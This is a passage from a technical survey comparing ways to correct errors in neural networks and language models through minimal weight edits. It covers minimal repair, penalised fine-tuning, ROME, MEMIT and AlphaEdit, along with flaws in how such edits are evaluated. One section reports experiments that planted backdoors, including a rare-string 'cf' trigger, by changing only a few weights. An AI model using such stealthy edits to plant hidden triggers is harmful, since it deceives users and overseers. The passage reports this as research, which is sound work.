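| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | 0.043 (no flip) | 0.022 (no flip) | 8 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | 0.126 (no flip) | 0.074 (no flip) | 36 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | 0.130 (no flip) | 0.087 (no flip) | 61 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.110 | 0.090 (no flip) | 130 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 | 0.112 | 0.091 (no flip) | 130 |

At λ = 1 the answer flipped in every layer, with edits between 1.3 and 3.9 times the minimum. Most of the excess was overshoot. In layer 5, for example, the final margin was −14.17, although any margin below zero would have been enough. At λ = 100 the answer flipped only in layers 4 and 5, with edits within 7% of the minimum. At λ = 200 it did not flip in any layer. The simple formula predicts all 15 outcomes.

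No single λ suits every error, because the limit depends on the gap and on the sensitivity of the layer, and both vary from one input to the next. For one error, a maintainer can start with a large λ and lower it until the answer changes. When hundreds of errors share one λ, the hardest may stay wrong while the easiest are corrected more than necessary.

A penalty can also make it worthwhile to train several layers at once. Evans and Tanner changed the label of one of 1,000 training points and retrained a ten-layer linear network on the whole set, with λ = 0.001. The edit became smaller as they allowed more layers to change. Because that network had no ReLUs, the edit could not switch any off, which was the main hazard in the toy example.

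The penalty can also be larger for weights that mattered in the original training, as in elastic weight consolidation. When Sinitsin and colleagues added this penalty to plain gradient descent on the third group of layers, the average change in test error fell from 5.3 to 1.92 points. With RMSProp, it fell from 1.77 to 1.24 points, but 1.9% of the edits then failed.

### Minimal repair and fine-tuning compared

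Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their decoupled method with two kinds of fine-tuning on SqueezeNet. The first trained all weights until the network classified every chosen image correctly. The second trained a single layer and penalized both the number of weights changed and the size of the largest change. It also held back a quarter of the images and stopped when accuracy on them began to drop. The table gives drawdown in percentage points, with two values where they tried batches of 2 and 16 images.

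| Images to correct | Minimal repair, best layer | Fine-tuning, all layers | Penalised fine-tuning, best layer | Images right after penalised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 10.2 and 8.2 | −0.7 and 0.0 | 24% and 28% |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 and 9.6 | −0.4 and −0.4 | 21.5% and 20% |
| 400 | 5.1 | 13.8 and 11.1 | −0.4 and −0.4 | 21.25% and 21% |
| 752 | 5.3 | 15.4 and 13.4 | −0.4 and −0.4 | 19.4% and 18.2% |

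Minimal repair and full fine-tuning both got all 752 images right, but fine-tuning lowered accuracy two to nine times as much. Penalised fine-tuning did not lower accuracy, but it corrected hardly any images beyond the 18.6% that the original network already got right.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's own extended results cast doubt on their claim that the guarantee of a minimal edit explains the lower drawdown. The figures for minimal repair come from whichever of ten layers had the lowest drawdown. In the worst layer, drawdown was between 39.0 and 58.8 points, far more than with fine-tuning, even though those edits were also the smallest possible for their layer. Choosing the right layer therefore mattered much more than minimising the edit. Full fine-tuning involved no choice of layer, because it changed every layer at once.

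Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the best layer using the same 500 or so images on which they reported drawdown, which somewhat inflates minimal repair's advantage over fine-tuning. On 752 images, fine-tuning took 82 or 153 minutes, far longer than minimal repair in the best layer but less than the four hours needed to try all ten layers in sequence.

The penalised baseline's low success rate may be due more to its stopping rule than to the penalty. These images share no common fault, so learning some of them does little to correct the quarter held back, and the rule could therefore end training almost at once. A fairer test would have trained a well-chosen single layer until the model got every image right.

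Neither baseline included rehearsal, the mixing of ordinary examples into the training so that the model keeps its old answers. The comparison is reasonable for the case Sotoudeh and Thakur had in mind, in which the model's owner doesn't have the original data. They chose the learning rates and other settings after a small manual search.

#### Foggy digits

Fine-tuning compares better with minimal repair in the digit experiments than in the SqueezeNet ones. Minimal repair covered the whole line of mixtures between each clean digit and its foggy version, while fine-tuning trained on mixtures sampled from that line. The table gives drawdown on clean digits and generalisation to 10,000 other foggy digits, both in percentage points.

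| Lines | Minimal repair, hidden layer: drawdown, generalisation | Minimal repair, output layer | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3, 30.7 | 5.7, 32.1 | 56.0, 4.2 | 8.3, 27.5 |
| 25 | 1.8, 35.5 | 5.5, 38.3 | 36.5, 22.4 | 3.8, 51.0 |
| 50 | 2.6, 38.3 | 5.9, 44.5 | 85.2, −8.2 | 4.7, 55.8 |
| 100 | 2.4, 42.9 | 5.9, 46.0 | 31.4, 37.7 | 3.2, 60.0 |

Fine-tuning did very badly at the higher learning rate. With 50 lines, it never succeeded and was close to random guessing after 1,000 epochs. At the lower rate, with at least 25 lines, it beat the output-layer repair on both measures. With 100 lines, it gained 60.0 points on other foggy digits, compared with 46.0 for the output-layer repair and 42.9 for the hidden-layer repair. Fine-tuning's drawdown was only 0.8 points higher than the hidden-layer repair's, and it took 1.6 seconds, while the hidden-layer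 repair took almost 11 minutes.

The objective for a minimal edit does not reward learning about fog in general. Fine-tuning changes the weights more than the fix requires, and when the errors share a cause, some of the extra change is useful. With only ten lines, there was less to learn from, and both repairs had lower drawdown and better generalisation than fine-tuning.

Penalised fine-tuning again changed the model too little. It got between 56% and 71% of its sampled points right. Accuracy fell by at most 1.9 percentage points on clean digits and rose by at most 17.9 on foggy ones.

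#### Aircraft advisories

Minimal repair beats fine-tuning by the widest margin on ACAS Xu, partly because of how the researchers set up the comparison. They fine-tuned the network on random points from the ten slices that minimal repair had corrected, but the original network was wrong on only three of those points. After 1,000 epochs and 78 minutes, the fine-tuned network was wrong on 181. It also became wrong on 650 of 5,466 inputs that had been safe, while minimal repair introduced no errors on them.

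On violations outside the slices, however, fine-tuning left 216 of 5,466 uncorrected and minimal repair left 290. Penalised fine-tuning of either of the last two layers corrected all 5,466 and broke fewer than 1% of the safe inputs, in under three seconds. But it misclassified between 10 and 50 of the sampled points. That may be unacceptable for a collision-avoidance system, and gradient descent cannot guarantee that no errors remain.

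### Changing only a few weights

Adding an L1 penalty on weight change to fine-tuning favours solutions that leave most weights unchanged. *Neural Network Surgery* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) adds λ‖δ‖₁ to the loss, where δ is the total change in the weights, and applies this penalty by soft thresholding. After each training step, the method moves every weight's total change towards zero by the learning rate times λ, and sets any change smaller than that to exactly zero.

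Most of their tests inserted a backdoor instead of fixing an error, but both tasks involve teaching the model one new response while preserving its other responses. They measured side effects with a consistency score, the correlation between the model's scores on individual inputs before and after tuning. The results below are for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 11 million weights and an original accuracy of 93.9%.

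| Method | Weights changed | Accuracy | Backdoor success | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11 million | 92.7% | 98.6% | 0.572 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.2 | 488 | 92.3% | 94.6% | 0.715 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.5 | 19 | 58.1% | 57.6% | 0.222 |
| Dynamic selection | 500 | 94.0% | 98.3% | 0.819 |
| Dynamic selection | 3 | 91.5% | 95.5% | 0.683 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lost little accuracy because the training also included the normal training images, but its low consistency shows that many individual answers changed. The L1 penalty improved consistency but still did worse than dynamic selection, which has no penalty. Dynamic selection starts by training all the weights. At intervals, it resets the weights that have changed least and freezes them at their original values, until only the chosen number can still change. In the overall ranking of seven methods, the L1 penalty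 beat only a random choice of weights.

A likely reason is that soft thresholding shrinks the useful changes along with the useless ones, whereas dynamic selection lets the weights it selects change as much as the edit requires. The result is also sensitive to the penalty's strength, λ. In a language model that classifies film reviews, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.2% to 11.2%, although the edit still changed 22 million weights.

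The edits are tiny largely because of the task. To plant a backdoor triggered by the letters "cf", dynamic selection changed 1,000 weights, more than half of them in the model's representation of "cf". That string hardly ever occurs in normal text, so changing its weights disturbs very little else. An ordinary error is seldom tied to such a rare string. When Zhang and colleagues taught a small dialogue model to avoid a list of offensive words, they needed to change 5 million of its 22 million weights. Both this edit and ordinary fine-tuning cut the share of offending replies from 2.2% to zero, and consistency rose only from 0.312 to 0.390.

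### Protecting the outputs instead of the weights

A penalty on weight change protects the model's behaviour indirectly. *KLOD* takes the direct route and penalises changes in the output probabilities. Its method fine-tunes a single weight matrix in a language model with a loss that has three parts:

- The first raises the probability of each token in the new answer, but only until it reaches 85%. This removes the endless reward for a larger lead.
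- The second applies where the model predicts the new answer. It leaves out the target token, rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one, and keeps them close to those of the original model.
- The third keeps all the next-token predictions within the question itself close to the original ones.

The method needs a copy of the model from before the edit, but none of the original training data. The table compares it with LocFT-BF, which fine-tunes the same matrix with ordinary cross-entropy. Each run made 3,000 corrections together, and both methods scored at least 99.6% on efficacy. The CounterFact dataset contains deliberately false facts, and ZsRE contains questions and answers.

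| Model and dataset | Generalisation, cross-entropy | Generalisation, KLOD | Locality, cross-entropy | Locality, KLOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 55.8 | 47.4 | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact | 55.2 | 68.1 | 8.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 89.2 | 86.9 | 51.2 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ZsRE | 88.6 | 87.9 | 68.7 | 78.5 |

Stopping at 85% did almost nothing by itself, raising locality only from 1.9 to 2.0 with Llama 3 on CounterFact. Removing only the second part of the loss reduced locality from 44.8 to 9.2, while removing only the third reduced it to 41.3. So on this dataset, the main harm came from cross-entropy rearranging the wrong answers. On ZsRE, the second and third parts mattered about equally.

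The 85% threshold controls a trade-off between generalisation and locality. When the researchers raised it to practically 100%, generalisation on the same test rose from 47.4 to 62.4 and locality fell from 44.8 to 19.5. Both scores were still higher than with ordinary cross-entropy.

KLOD's aim can conflict with keeping the weight change small. If we applied it to an output layer with thousands of classes, the correct class might have only one rival to beat. The smallest L2 edit would raise the correct class's score and lower the rival's. Keeping the wrong classes in proportion rules out lowering the rival alone, so nearly all the change has to come from raising the correct class. The resulting edit is about 41% larger in L2, but it preserves the order of all the other answers, so someone who cares about the model's second and third choices might well prefer it.

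### Preparing a model for correction

An owner who expects mistakes can train the model in advance to be easier to correct. Sinitsin and colleagues call this editable training. They repeatedly pick an image and a random label, run up to ten steps of gradient descent to impose that label, and measure whether the edit succeeded and how much it changed the predictions on other images. Both measurements go into the loss, so gradient descent adjusts the original weights to make future edits succeed with less effect on other predictions.

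On CIFAR-10, this cut the average change in test error after an edit from 1.77 to 0.86 points and barely changed the model's accuracy before any edit. A stronger emphasis on locality reduced the average change to 0.65 points but raised the unedited model's error rate from 6.3% to 7.2%. Training took about two and a half times as long.

For larger models, they prepared an already trained network for editing by training it further, which took less than 48 hours on one graphics processor. They tested it with 1,000 separate corrections on the same collection of difficult photographs that Sotoudeh and Thakur later used. Drawdown on 50,000 ordinary images was 4.54 points for the original network. Further training without the editing terms reduced it to 1.62, so part of the benefit came from the extra training alone. Editable training with random labels reduced it to 0.31. Editable training with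 labels that the model already ranked about as high as it ranked the right answers for such difficult photographs reduced it to 0.15. Each edit took less than 150 milliseconds.

They also checked whether a correction carried over to the most similar image in the test set. The edited model predicted the edited class for about 86% of altered versions of that image. They count this as good generalisation, but they paired the images by visual similarity, so some pairs may have had different correct labels. In those cases the edit would have given the similar image a wrong label.

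### Choosing a method

There is little reason to fine-tune for one error in the output layer, because the closed form gives the smallest edit directly. Fine-tuning becomes attractive in deeper layers and larger models. The exact solvers have handled models with up to 1.7 billion weights by editing a few late layers. KLOD took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per correction on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using three consumer graphics cards. With any training method, the maintainer can try shrinking the finished edit step by step and keep the smallest version that still works.

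Whether the errors have something in common matters more than how many there are. A model can learn about fog from hundreds of foggy digits, and a carefully tuned fine-tuning run learned more from them than the minimal edits did. If the errors are hundreds of unrelated photographs, the model learns little beyond their labels. Changing the weights more than the fix requires then has no obvious benefit, and a minimal edit in a well-chosen layer is probably the better choice.

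A maintainer with the original data can rehearse on it and can also test candidate layers and learning rates before choosing. Without that data, the next best resource is a copy of the old model, which is all that KLOD's loss needs. A plain penalty on weight change needs even less, but its λ has to suit the error. Editable training is an option only for someone who can retrain the model or train it further, and it is worthwhile only if many corrections follow.

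Gradient descent is unsuitable when the correction must hold for every input in a region. It can miss errors between its sample points, and when it fails, we can't tell whether the correction is impossible or the learning rate was wrong. A linear program can determine whether the correction is possible for the layer and the form of edit it covers.

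## Fact editing in language models as a minimal edit with a different norm

The L1, L2 and L-infinity norms measure the size of the weight changes, regardless of which inputs pass through those weights. Several well-known methods for changing facts in language models instead minimise a norm that measures how much the edit changes a layer's output on ordinary text. Most of them build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) presented in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

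### A feed-forward matrix as a store of facts

A language model represents each input token as a list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer updates. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies the resulting activations by a second matrix W, and adds the product to the hidden state.

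ROME treats W as a store of keys and values. The key, k, is the list of activations entering W, and its value is the output Wk. When the model reads "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the key at the last token of "Space Needle" identifies the tower, and the value carries information about it, such as its location in Seattle. ROME edits the fact by changing W so that the same key gives a different value.

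Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 facts it knew, and added noise to the numbers representing each sentence's subject. The noise lowered the right answer's average probability from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the original internal states to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and attention outputs only 1.6. ROME therefore edits W in one middle layer, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. Datta and colleagues later found that tracing doesn't reliably identify the best layer to edit.

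### The edit that disturbs ordinary text least

Let r be the change that the value needs. The edit Δ has to satisfy Δk = r. On any other key k′, it shifts the output by Δk′, which ought to be small. The average squared shift over ordinary text is

$$\text{average of } \|\Delta k'\|_2^2 \;=\; \operatorname{tr}(\Delta\, C\, \Delta^{\top}), \qquad C=\text{average of } k'k'^{\top}.$$

The diagonal entries of C are the neurons' average squared activations, and the other entries record which neurons tend to be active together.

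We can minimise this quantity one row of Δ at a time. For a row δ that must change its output by r_i, the problem is to minimise δᵀCδ subject to δ·k = r_i. A Lagrange multiplier gives Cδ = λk, so δ is a multiple of C⁻¹k, and the constraint fixes the multiple. Stacking the rows gives ROME's update:

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}, \qquad \text{average squared disturbance}=\frac{\|r\|_2^2}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

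Meng and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They assume that training made W the best least-squares fit to a set of stored key–value pairs, then find the best fit to those pairs that also stores the new pair exactly. Language models aren't trained that way, but the derivation above doesn't need that assumption.

If C is the identity matrix, the update becomes rkᵀ/‖k‖², the smallest L2 edit, which is also Evans and Tanner's formula for a single input. (The background section of Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, gives this plain version as ROME's update, but the original includes C.)

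As an example, suppose a matrix has two inputs and one output, the key is k = (1, 1), the needed change is r = 1, and C = diag(4, 1), so ordinary text uses the first neuron more heavily than the second. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25.

| | Plain L2 minimum | Weighted minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| L2 size | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Average squared disturbance | 1.25 | 0.80 |
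| Shift on the key (3, 0) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Shift on the key (0, 3) | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The weighted edit has a larger L2 norm than the plain edit but disturbs ordinary inputs less, because it puts most of the change on the second neuron, which those inputs seldom activate. For an unusual input that relies on that neuron, the weighted edit causes more disturbance than the plain edit, as the last row shows.

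The weighted norm also corrects a fault of the plain norms, which depend on how the network happens to scale its activations and weights. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes C to match, so the edit's weighted size stays the same. However, the norm measures disturbance only at the output of W, not how strongly later layers amplify it or whether any answer changes.

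C also reflects average text, because ROME estimates it from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia, nearly all of which have nothing to do with the subject of the edit. The edit is most likely to disturb subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's key, and these are too rare to have much influence on C.

### Finding the key and the target value

ROME has to find k and r before it can apply the formula. It computes the key by running the subject's name through the model after various short random texts and averaging the activations. For the target value, it uses up to 20 steps of gradient descent to search for an output of the edited layer that makes the model give the new answer. One part of the loss rewards the new answer, and another keeps the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to the original, so that the model still describes Pierre Curie, for example, as a person. The whole edit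 takes about two seconds with GPT-2 XL.

So ROME solves only the last step exactly. Its edit has the smallest weighted size for one layer, one key and one target value, but a different target might have worked with a smaller edit. By the formula above, the disturbance is proportional to the squared length of r, so the best target is the successful one closest to the current value. ROME's search doesn't minimize that distance. It stops early only when the loss falls to 0.05, which requires the new answer's tokens to reach a typical probability of about 95%, far more than they need to become the top choice. The target value therefore overshoots, as the weights do in ordinary fine-tuning.

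Later methods limit the overshoot with caps, though a cap doesn't find the smallest edit. For MEMIT, ROME's successor, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) allows up to 25 steps and limits the change in the hidden state to 0.75 times the state's original length in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

### ROME against earlier methods

By 2022, plain fine-tuning had two main alternatives. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues proposed fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight can change, which caps the edit's L-infinity norm. After each gradient step, the method moves any weight that has passed the limit back to it. Meng and colleagues set this limit at 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL. MEND, published in 2021 by Mitchell and colleagues, trains a second network to turn the fine-tuning gradient for a fact into a weight change. An edit then takes about a tenth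 of a second, but training the second network takes hours or days.

Meng and colleagues compared these methods on their own dataset, CounterFact. They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J. An edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. To measure locality, they checked whether the old answer remained more probable than the new one for related subjects that share the old answer. The table gives efficacy, generalisation and locality, in that order.

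| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2, 24.7, 78.1 | 16.3, 18.6, 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0, 87.9, 40.4 | 100.0, 96.6, 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with L-infinity limit | 99.1, 48.7, 70.3 | 99.6, 47.9, 78.6 |
| MEND | 99.1, 65.4, 37.9 | 97.4, 53.6, 53.9 |
| ROME | 100.0, 96.4, 75.4 | 99.9, 99.1, 78.9 |

Fine-tuning spread the new answer to related subjects. The L-infinity limit prevented most of this spread but also kept the correction from reaching paraphrases. Only ROME did well on both related subjects and paraphrases. Training MEND on CounterFact raised its generalisation to 97.0 with GPT-2 XL, but its locality fell to 5.5.

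These results don't show how much of ROME's advantage comes from its norm. In GPT-2 XL, the fine-tuning baselines edited layers 1 and 0, while ROME edited layer 18. ROME also computed its key and value over various preceding texts. Leaving those texts out lowered its overall score only from 89.2 to 86.1, so they explain little of the gap. The choice of layer could explain much more.

Fifteen volunteers also compared texts that models wrote after 50 different edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to pick ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than to pick text from fine-tuning with the L-infinity limit. But they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, which the automatic scores did not show.

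### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME stores one fact exactly. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, presented MEMIT, which stores thousands of facts at once and accepts a small error on each. It puts the new keys into the columns of a matrix K₁ and the needed changes into the columns of R, and minimises the squared error on the new facts plus λ times the average disturbance of ordinary text. The solution is

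$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(\lambda C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},$$

with λ typically set to 15,000. This relates to ROME as penalised fine-tuning relates to the minimal edit. For a single fact, the formula simplifies to

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{\lambda+s}, \qquad s=k^{\top}C^{-1}k.$$

This is ROME's edit multiplied by s/(λ + s), so applying it once makes only that fraction of the requested change. The average of s over ordinary keys is the number of inputs to W, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. A key with that value of s would get about half of the change, and rarer keys get more because their s is larger.

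MEMIT makes up much of the shortfall by editing several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce at the subject's last token. The target for the layer 3 edit is a sixth of the needed change. MEMIT then measures what remains and sets the layer 4 target to a fifth of it. The fraction grows with each layer until the layer 8 target is everything still missing. If every edit achieved half its target, the six together would deliver about 77% of the needed change, ignoring any effect that the edits have on the layers in between.

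Meng and colleagues spread the edit over several layers partly because Zhu and colleagues had found models more robust when weight changes were small. Splitting an edit evenly over six equally sensitive layers reduces its L2 size by 59%, but may not reduce its effect on other inputs. Each layer adds its output to the same hidden state, and all six edits push in roughly the same direction. If another subject's key overlaps with the edited one equally at every layer, the six small shifts add up to the shift a single large edit would cause. Spreading helps when another subject's key overlaps strongly at one layer and weakly at others, because it averages the overlap.

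MEMIT was far better than earlier methods at storing many facts. With 10,000 corrections from ZsRE in GPT-J, it reached 96.7% efficacy and 89.7% generalisation. Fine-tuning with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, reached 69.6% and 64.8%. MEND and ROME applied repeatedly both scored below the unedited model's 26.4% efficacy.

### AlphaEdit: avoiding the directions that stored facts use

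*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty on disturbance with a hard constraint. The method collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions in key space along which these keys have almost no component. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of each edit that lies along those directions. If the keys have exactly zero component there, the edit does not change the layer's output for any of them.

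Within the permitted directions, AlphaEdit fits the new facts with a penalty on the edit's L2 size, plus a term that protects earlier edits. For one fact and no earlier edits, the result is

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(Pk)^{\top}}{1+k^{\top}Pk}.$$

In terms of norms, AlphaEdit applies an infinite penalty to weight changes along directions that the stored facts use, and the ordinary L2 penalty to changes along other directions. ROME's norm increases the penalty gradually the more a direction is used.

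Forbidding changes to the outputs for stored facts can leave too little room for the correction. For example, suppose there are three neurons, the new fact's key is k = (1, 1, 0.1), and stored facts never activate the third neuron. Only the third weight may change, and it would have to change by 10 to raise the output by 1. The output for an unforeseen input that gave this neuron an activation of 1 would then shift by 10. AlphaEdit's L2 penalty prevents such a large change, but the edit then makes only about 1% of the correction. The method therefore works only if a good part of the new key lies outside the directions that stored facts use.

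Real models seem to have such room, partly because Fang and colleagues apply the prohibition loosely. Few directions are completely unused, so they permit any direction whose eigenvalue, a measure of how much the stored keys use it, is at most 0.01, which makes the guarantee approximate.

In tests with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 for efficacy, 94.2 for generalisation and 67.9 for locality on Llama 3 8B, compared with 65.7, 64.7 and 51.6 for MEMIT. On GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was already 98.6, and AlphaEdit mainly raised locality, from 63.6 to 75.5.

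Suresh and Hariharan reran the Llama 3 test and got nearly the same results, with a locality of 69.0. The unedited model had scored 89.5, so locality fell by about 20 points despite the proof that editing preserves stored facts. The proof holds only approximately and only for the sampled keys, while CounterFact's locality questions concern close neighbours of the edited subjects. Suresh and Hariharan also found that AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families and faded after about 5,000 edits.

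### The contest with fine-tuning

Later researchers attributed much of fine-tuning's poor performance in early fact-editing tests to how those tests had run it. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, trained the model only on the tokens of the new answer, instead of the whole sentence, and added more training examples. With these changes, fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors at making many edits at once and did respectably on single edits.

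Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found a more basic mistake in earlier comparisons, which had trained the model on one fact until it was learned, then moved on to the next and never gone back. Later facts therefore overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary training goes through the whole set repeatedly. On 1,000 ZsRE facts with Llama 3 8B, switching to the ordinary order raised the efficacy of FT-M, a common fine-tuning baseline, from 75.3% to 99.7% and its generalisation from 67.2% to 91.8%. Using several facts in each training step also reduced the damage to the model's general abilities.

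They then tried 160 places to fine-tune in Llama 3 and chose a single feed-forward matrix in layer 22. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, later served as KLOD's baseline. The table compares it with two fact editors after 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Capability is the average accuracy on five general benchmarks, which was 57.3% before editing.

| Method | ZsRE: efficacy, generalisation, capability | CounterFact: efficacy, generalisation, capability |
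|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2, 23.3, 25.7 | 71.9, 48.5, 19.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5, 40.6, 54.7 | 94.3, 39.9, 54.1 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0, 75.8, 57.0 | 99.7, 33.2, 57.1 |

LocFT-BF also took about 0.3 seconds per edit, compared with more than 10 for AlphaEdit on ZsRE. On the other two models tested, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit's efficacy on ZsRE was only 3.3% and 2.7%, respectively.

The win for fine-tuning is incomplete. LocFT-BF generalised worse than MEMIT and AlphaEdit on CounterFact, where the test prompts put irrelevant text before the question. Both editors use such text when computing their edits, and LocFT-BF overtook them once its training included it too. More seriously, the capability score covers tasks such as arithmetic and translation but not neighbouring facts, on which LocFT-BF did very badly in the KLOD comparison.

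When a maintainer has only one error to fix, the order of training doesn't matter, because there is no second fact to overwrite the first. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the most relevant comparison. It tested single edits on questions that each model had actually got wrong. Every edit started from the original model. The edited model then answered in its own words, and another language model judged the answers. The table gives efficacy and generalisation in percent.

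| Model | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.1, 56.0 | 58.5, 41.1 | 55.2, 45.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.2, 50.3 | 55.5, 43.5 | 56.3, 48.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.0, 57.6 | 69.1, 57.0 | 64.9, 56.6 |

No method was clearly best. ROME and MEMIT corrected more errors than FT-M in Llama 3, but FT-M did at least as well on reworded questions in all three models, and clearly better in Llama 2. Single edits had only minor side effects. ROME's large advantage over fine-tuning in 2022 mostly disappears here, though the fine-tuning method, the questions and the scoring all differ from the earlier test.

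The strongest recent result for fact editing comes from a masked diffusion model. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted MEMIT to one of these models, LLaDA 8B, and compared it with constrained fine-tuning on the same 500 CounterFact facts. To make the comparison fair, they tried several strengths of the fine-tuning constraint and reported the best.

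Fine-tuning had higher efficacy than MEMIT, 99% against 91%, but its edits carried over to only 28% of paraphrases, compared with 56% for MEMIT. Both methods preserved the rest of the model about equally well. Accuracy on neighbouring facts was 18% before editing, 22% after fine-tuning and 19% after MEMIT, and general benchmark scores barely changed after either.

MEMIT did worse when the new answer had more than one token. Its search for a target value assumed that the whole answer was blank, but the model fills in one part of an answer before another. On a separate set of 200 facts with two-token answers, efficacy was 60%, the same as for fine-tuning. Park and Jo then included half-filled answers in the search, which raised efficacy to 87% and generalisation from 36% to 52%, compared with 21% for fine-tuning. These gains suggest that the choice of target value can matter as much as the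 method of minimising the weight change.

Fact editors are less suited to changing how a model makes judgements. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B score business proposals as each of nine experts would. AlphaEdit matched a larger share of the scores than fine-tuning for five experts, but its lead was at most 4.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning led by up to 25.6 points for the other four. This result isn't surprising, because a scoring style has no single subject whose key an editor could look up.

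### Whether the model has learned the fact

Many published success rates for fact editing come from tests that reveal part of the answer to the model. These tests usually use teacher forcing, which Liu and colleagues describe as feeding the model the question together with the correct answer and checking its prediction for each token of that answer. For example, one question in *The Mirage of Model Editing* asks whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. A model that would have started with the wrong first name still gets credit for producing "Coppola" after the evaluator has supplied "Horacio". The test also stops where the correct answer ends, so evaluators don't see anything the model would have added.

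Yang and colleagues changed these conditions step by step on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. The table shows the efficacy of single edits, in percent. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test: bare question, teacher forcing, credit for each matching token | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
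| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Language model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Nearly half of the apparent successes disappear, and the largest single loss comes from letting the model decide when to stop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, changed the subject or contradicted themselves. One correctly answered "April 1st", then wrote that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". In such cases the edit has probably changed the fact. The search for the target value rewards only the answer's own tokens, so the model has had no training in how to finish the sentence. The user still gets a bad response, but this should be easier to fix than an edit that never changed the fact.

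The paper's average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations, overstates the problem for weight edits. It averages six methods on Llama 2, two of which add separate memory modules and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The four methods that change existing weights averaged 52%. Researchers have since started to use stricter tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses answers built from the model's own tokens as a core measure. The LocFT-BF results above also come from such answers.

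An edited model can also produce the new answer but still choose the old one when offered both. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, call this surface compliance. They picked 1,000 ZsRE questions on which Llama 3 8B gave a consistent answer of its own, and edited the model to give the dataset's answers instead. They then asked it to choose between its old answer and the new one. Besides AlphaEdit, they tested RLEdit and UltraEdit, two fast editors that map each requested edit to a weight change. The last column shows the results after they overwrote the new answers with false ones and then edited the new answers back in.

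| Method | Gives the new answer in its own words | Chooses the new answer | Chooses it after the edit is undone and remade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1% | 33.7% | |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 34.2% |

AlphaEdit passes this test on the first round, since the model chose the new answer about as often as it wrote it. The other two editors changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it chose. When the questions also offered "uncertain" as an option, the models they edited chose the new answer less often than the unedited model did. So surface compliance is a fault of particular editors, not of weight editing in general. The last column shows that even AlphaEdit didn't recover its first result when the researchers restored the same facts, which should worry anyone who might have to correct an earlier edit.

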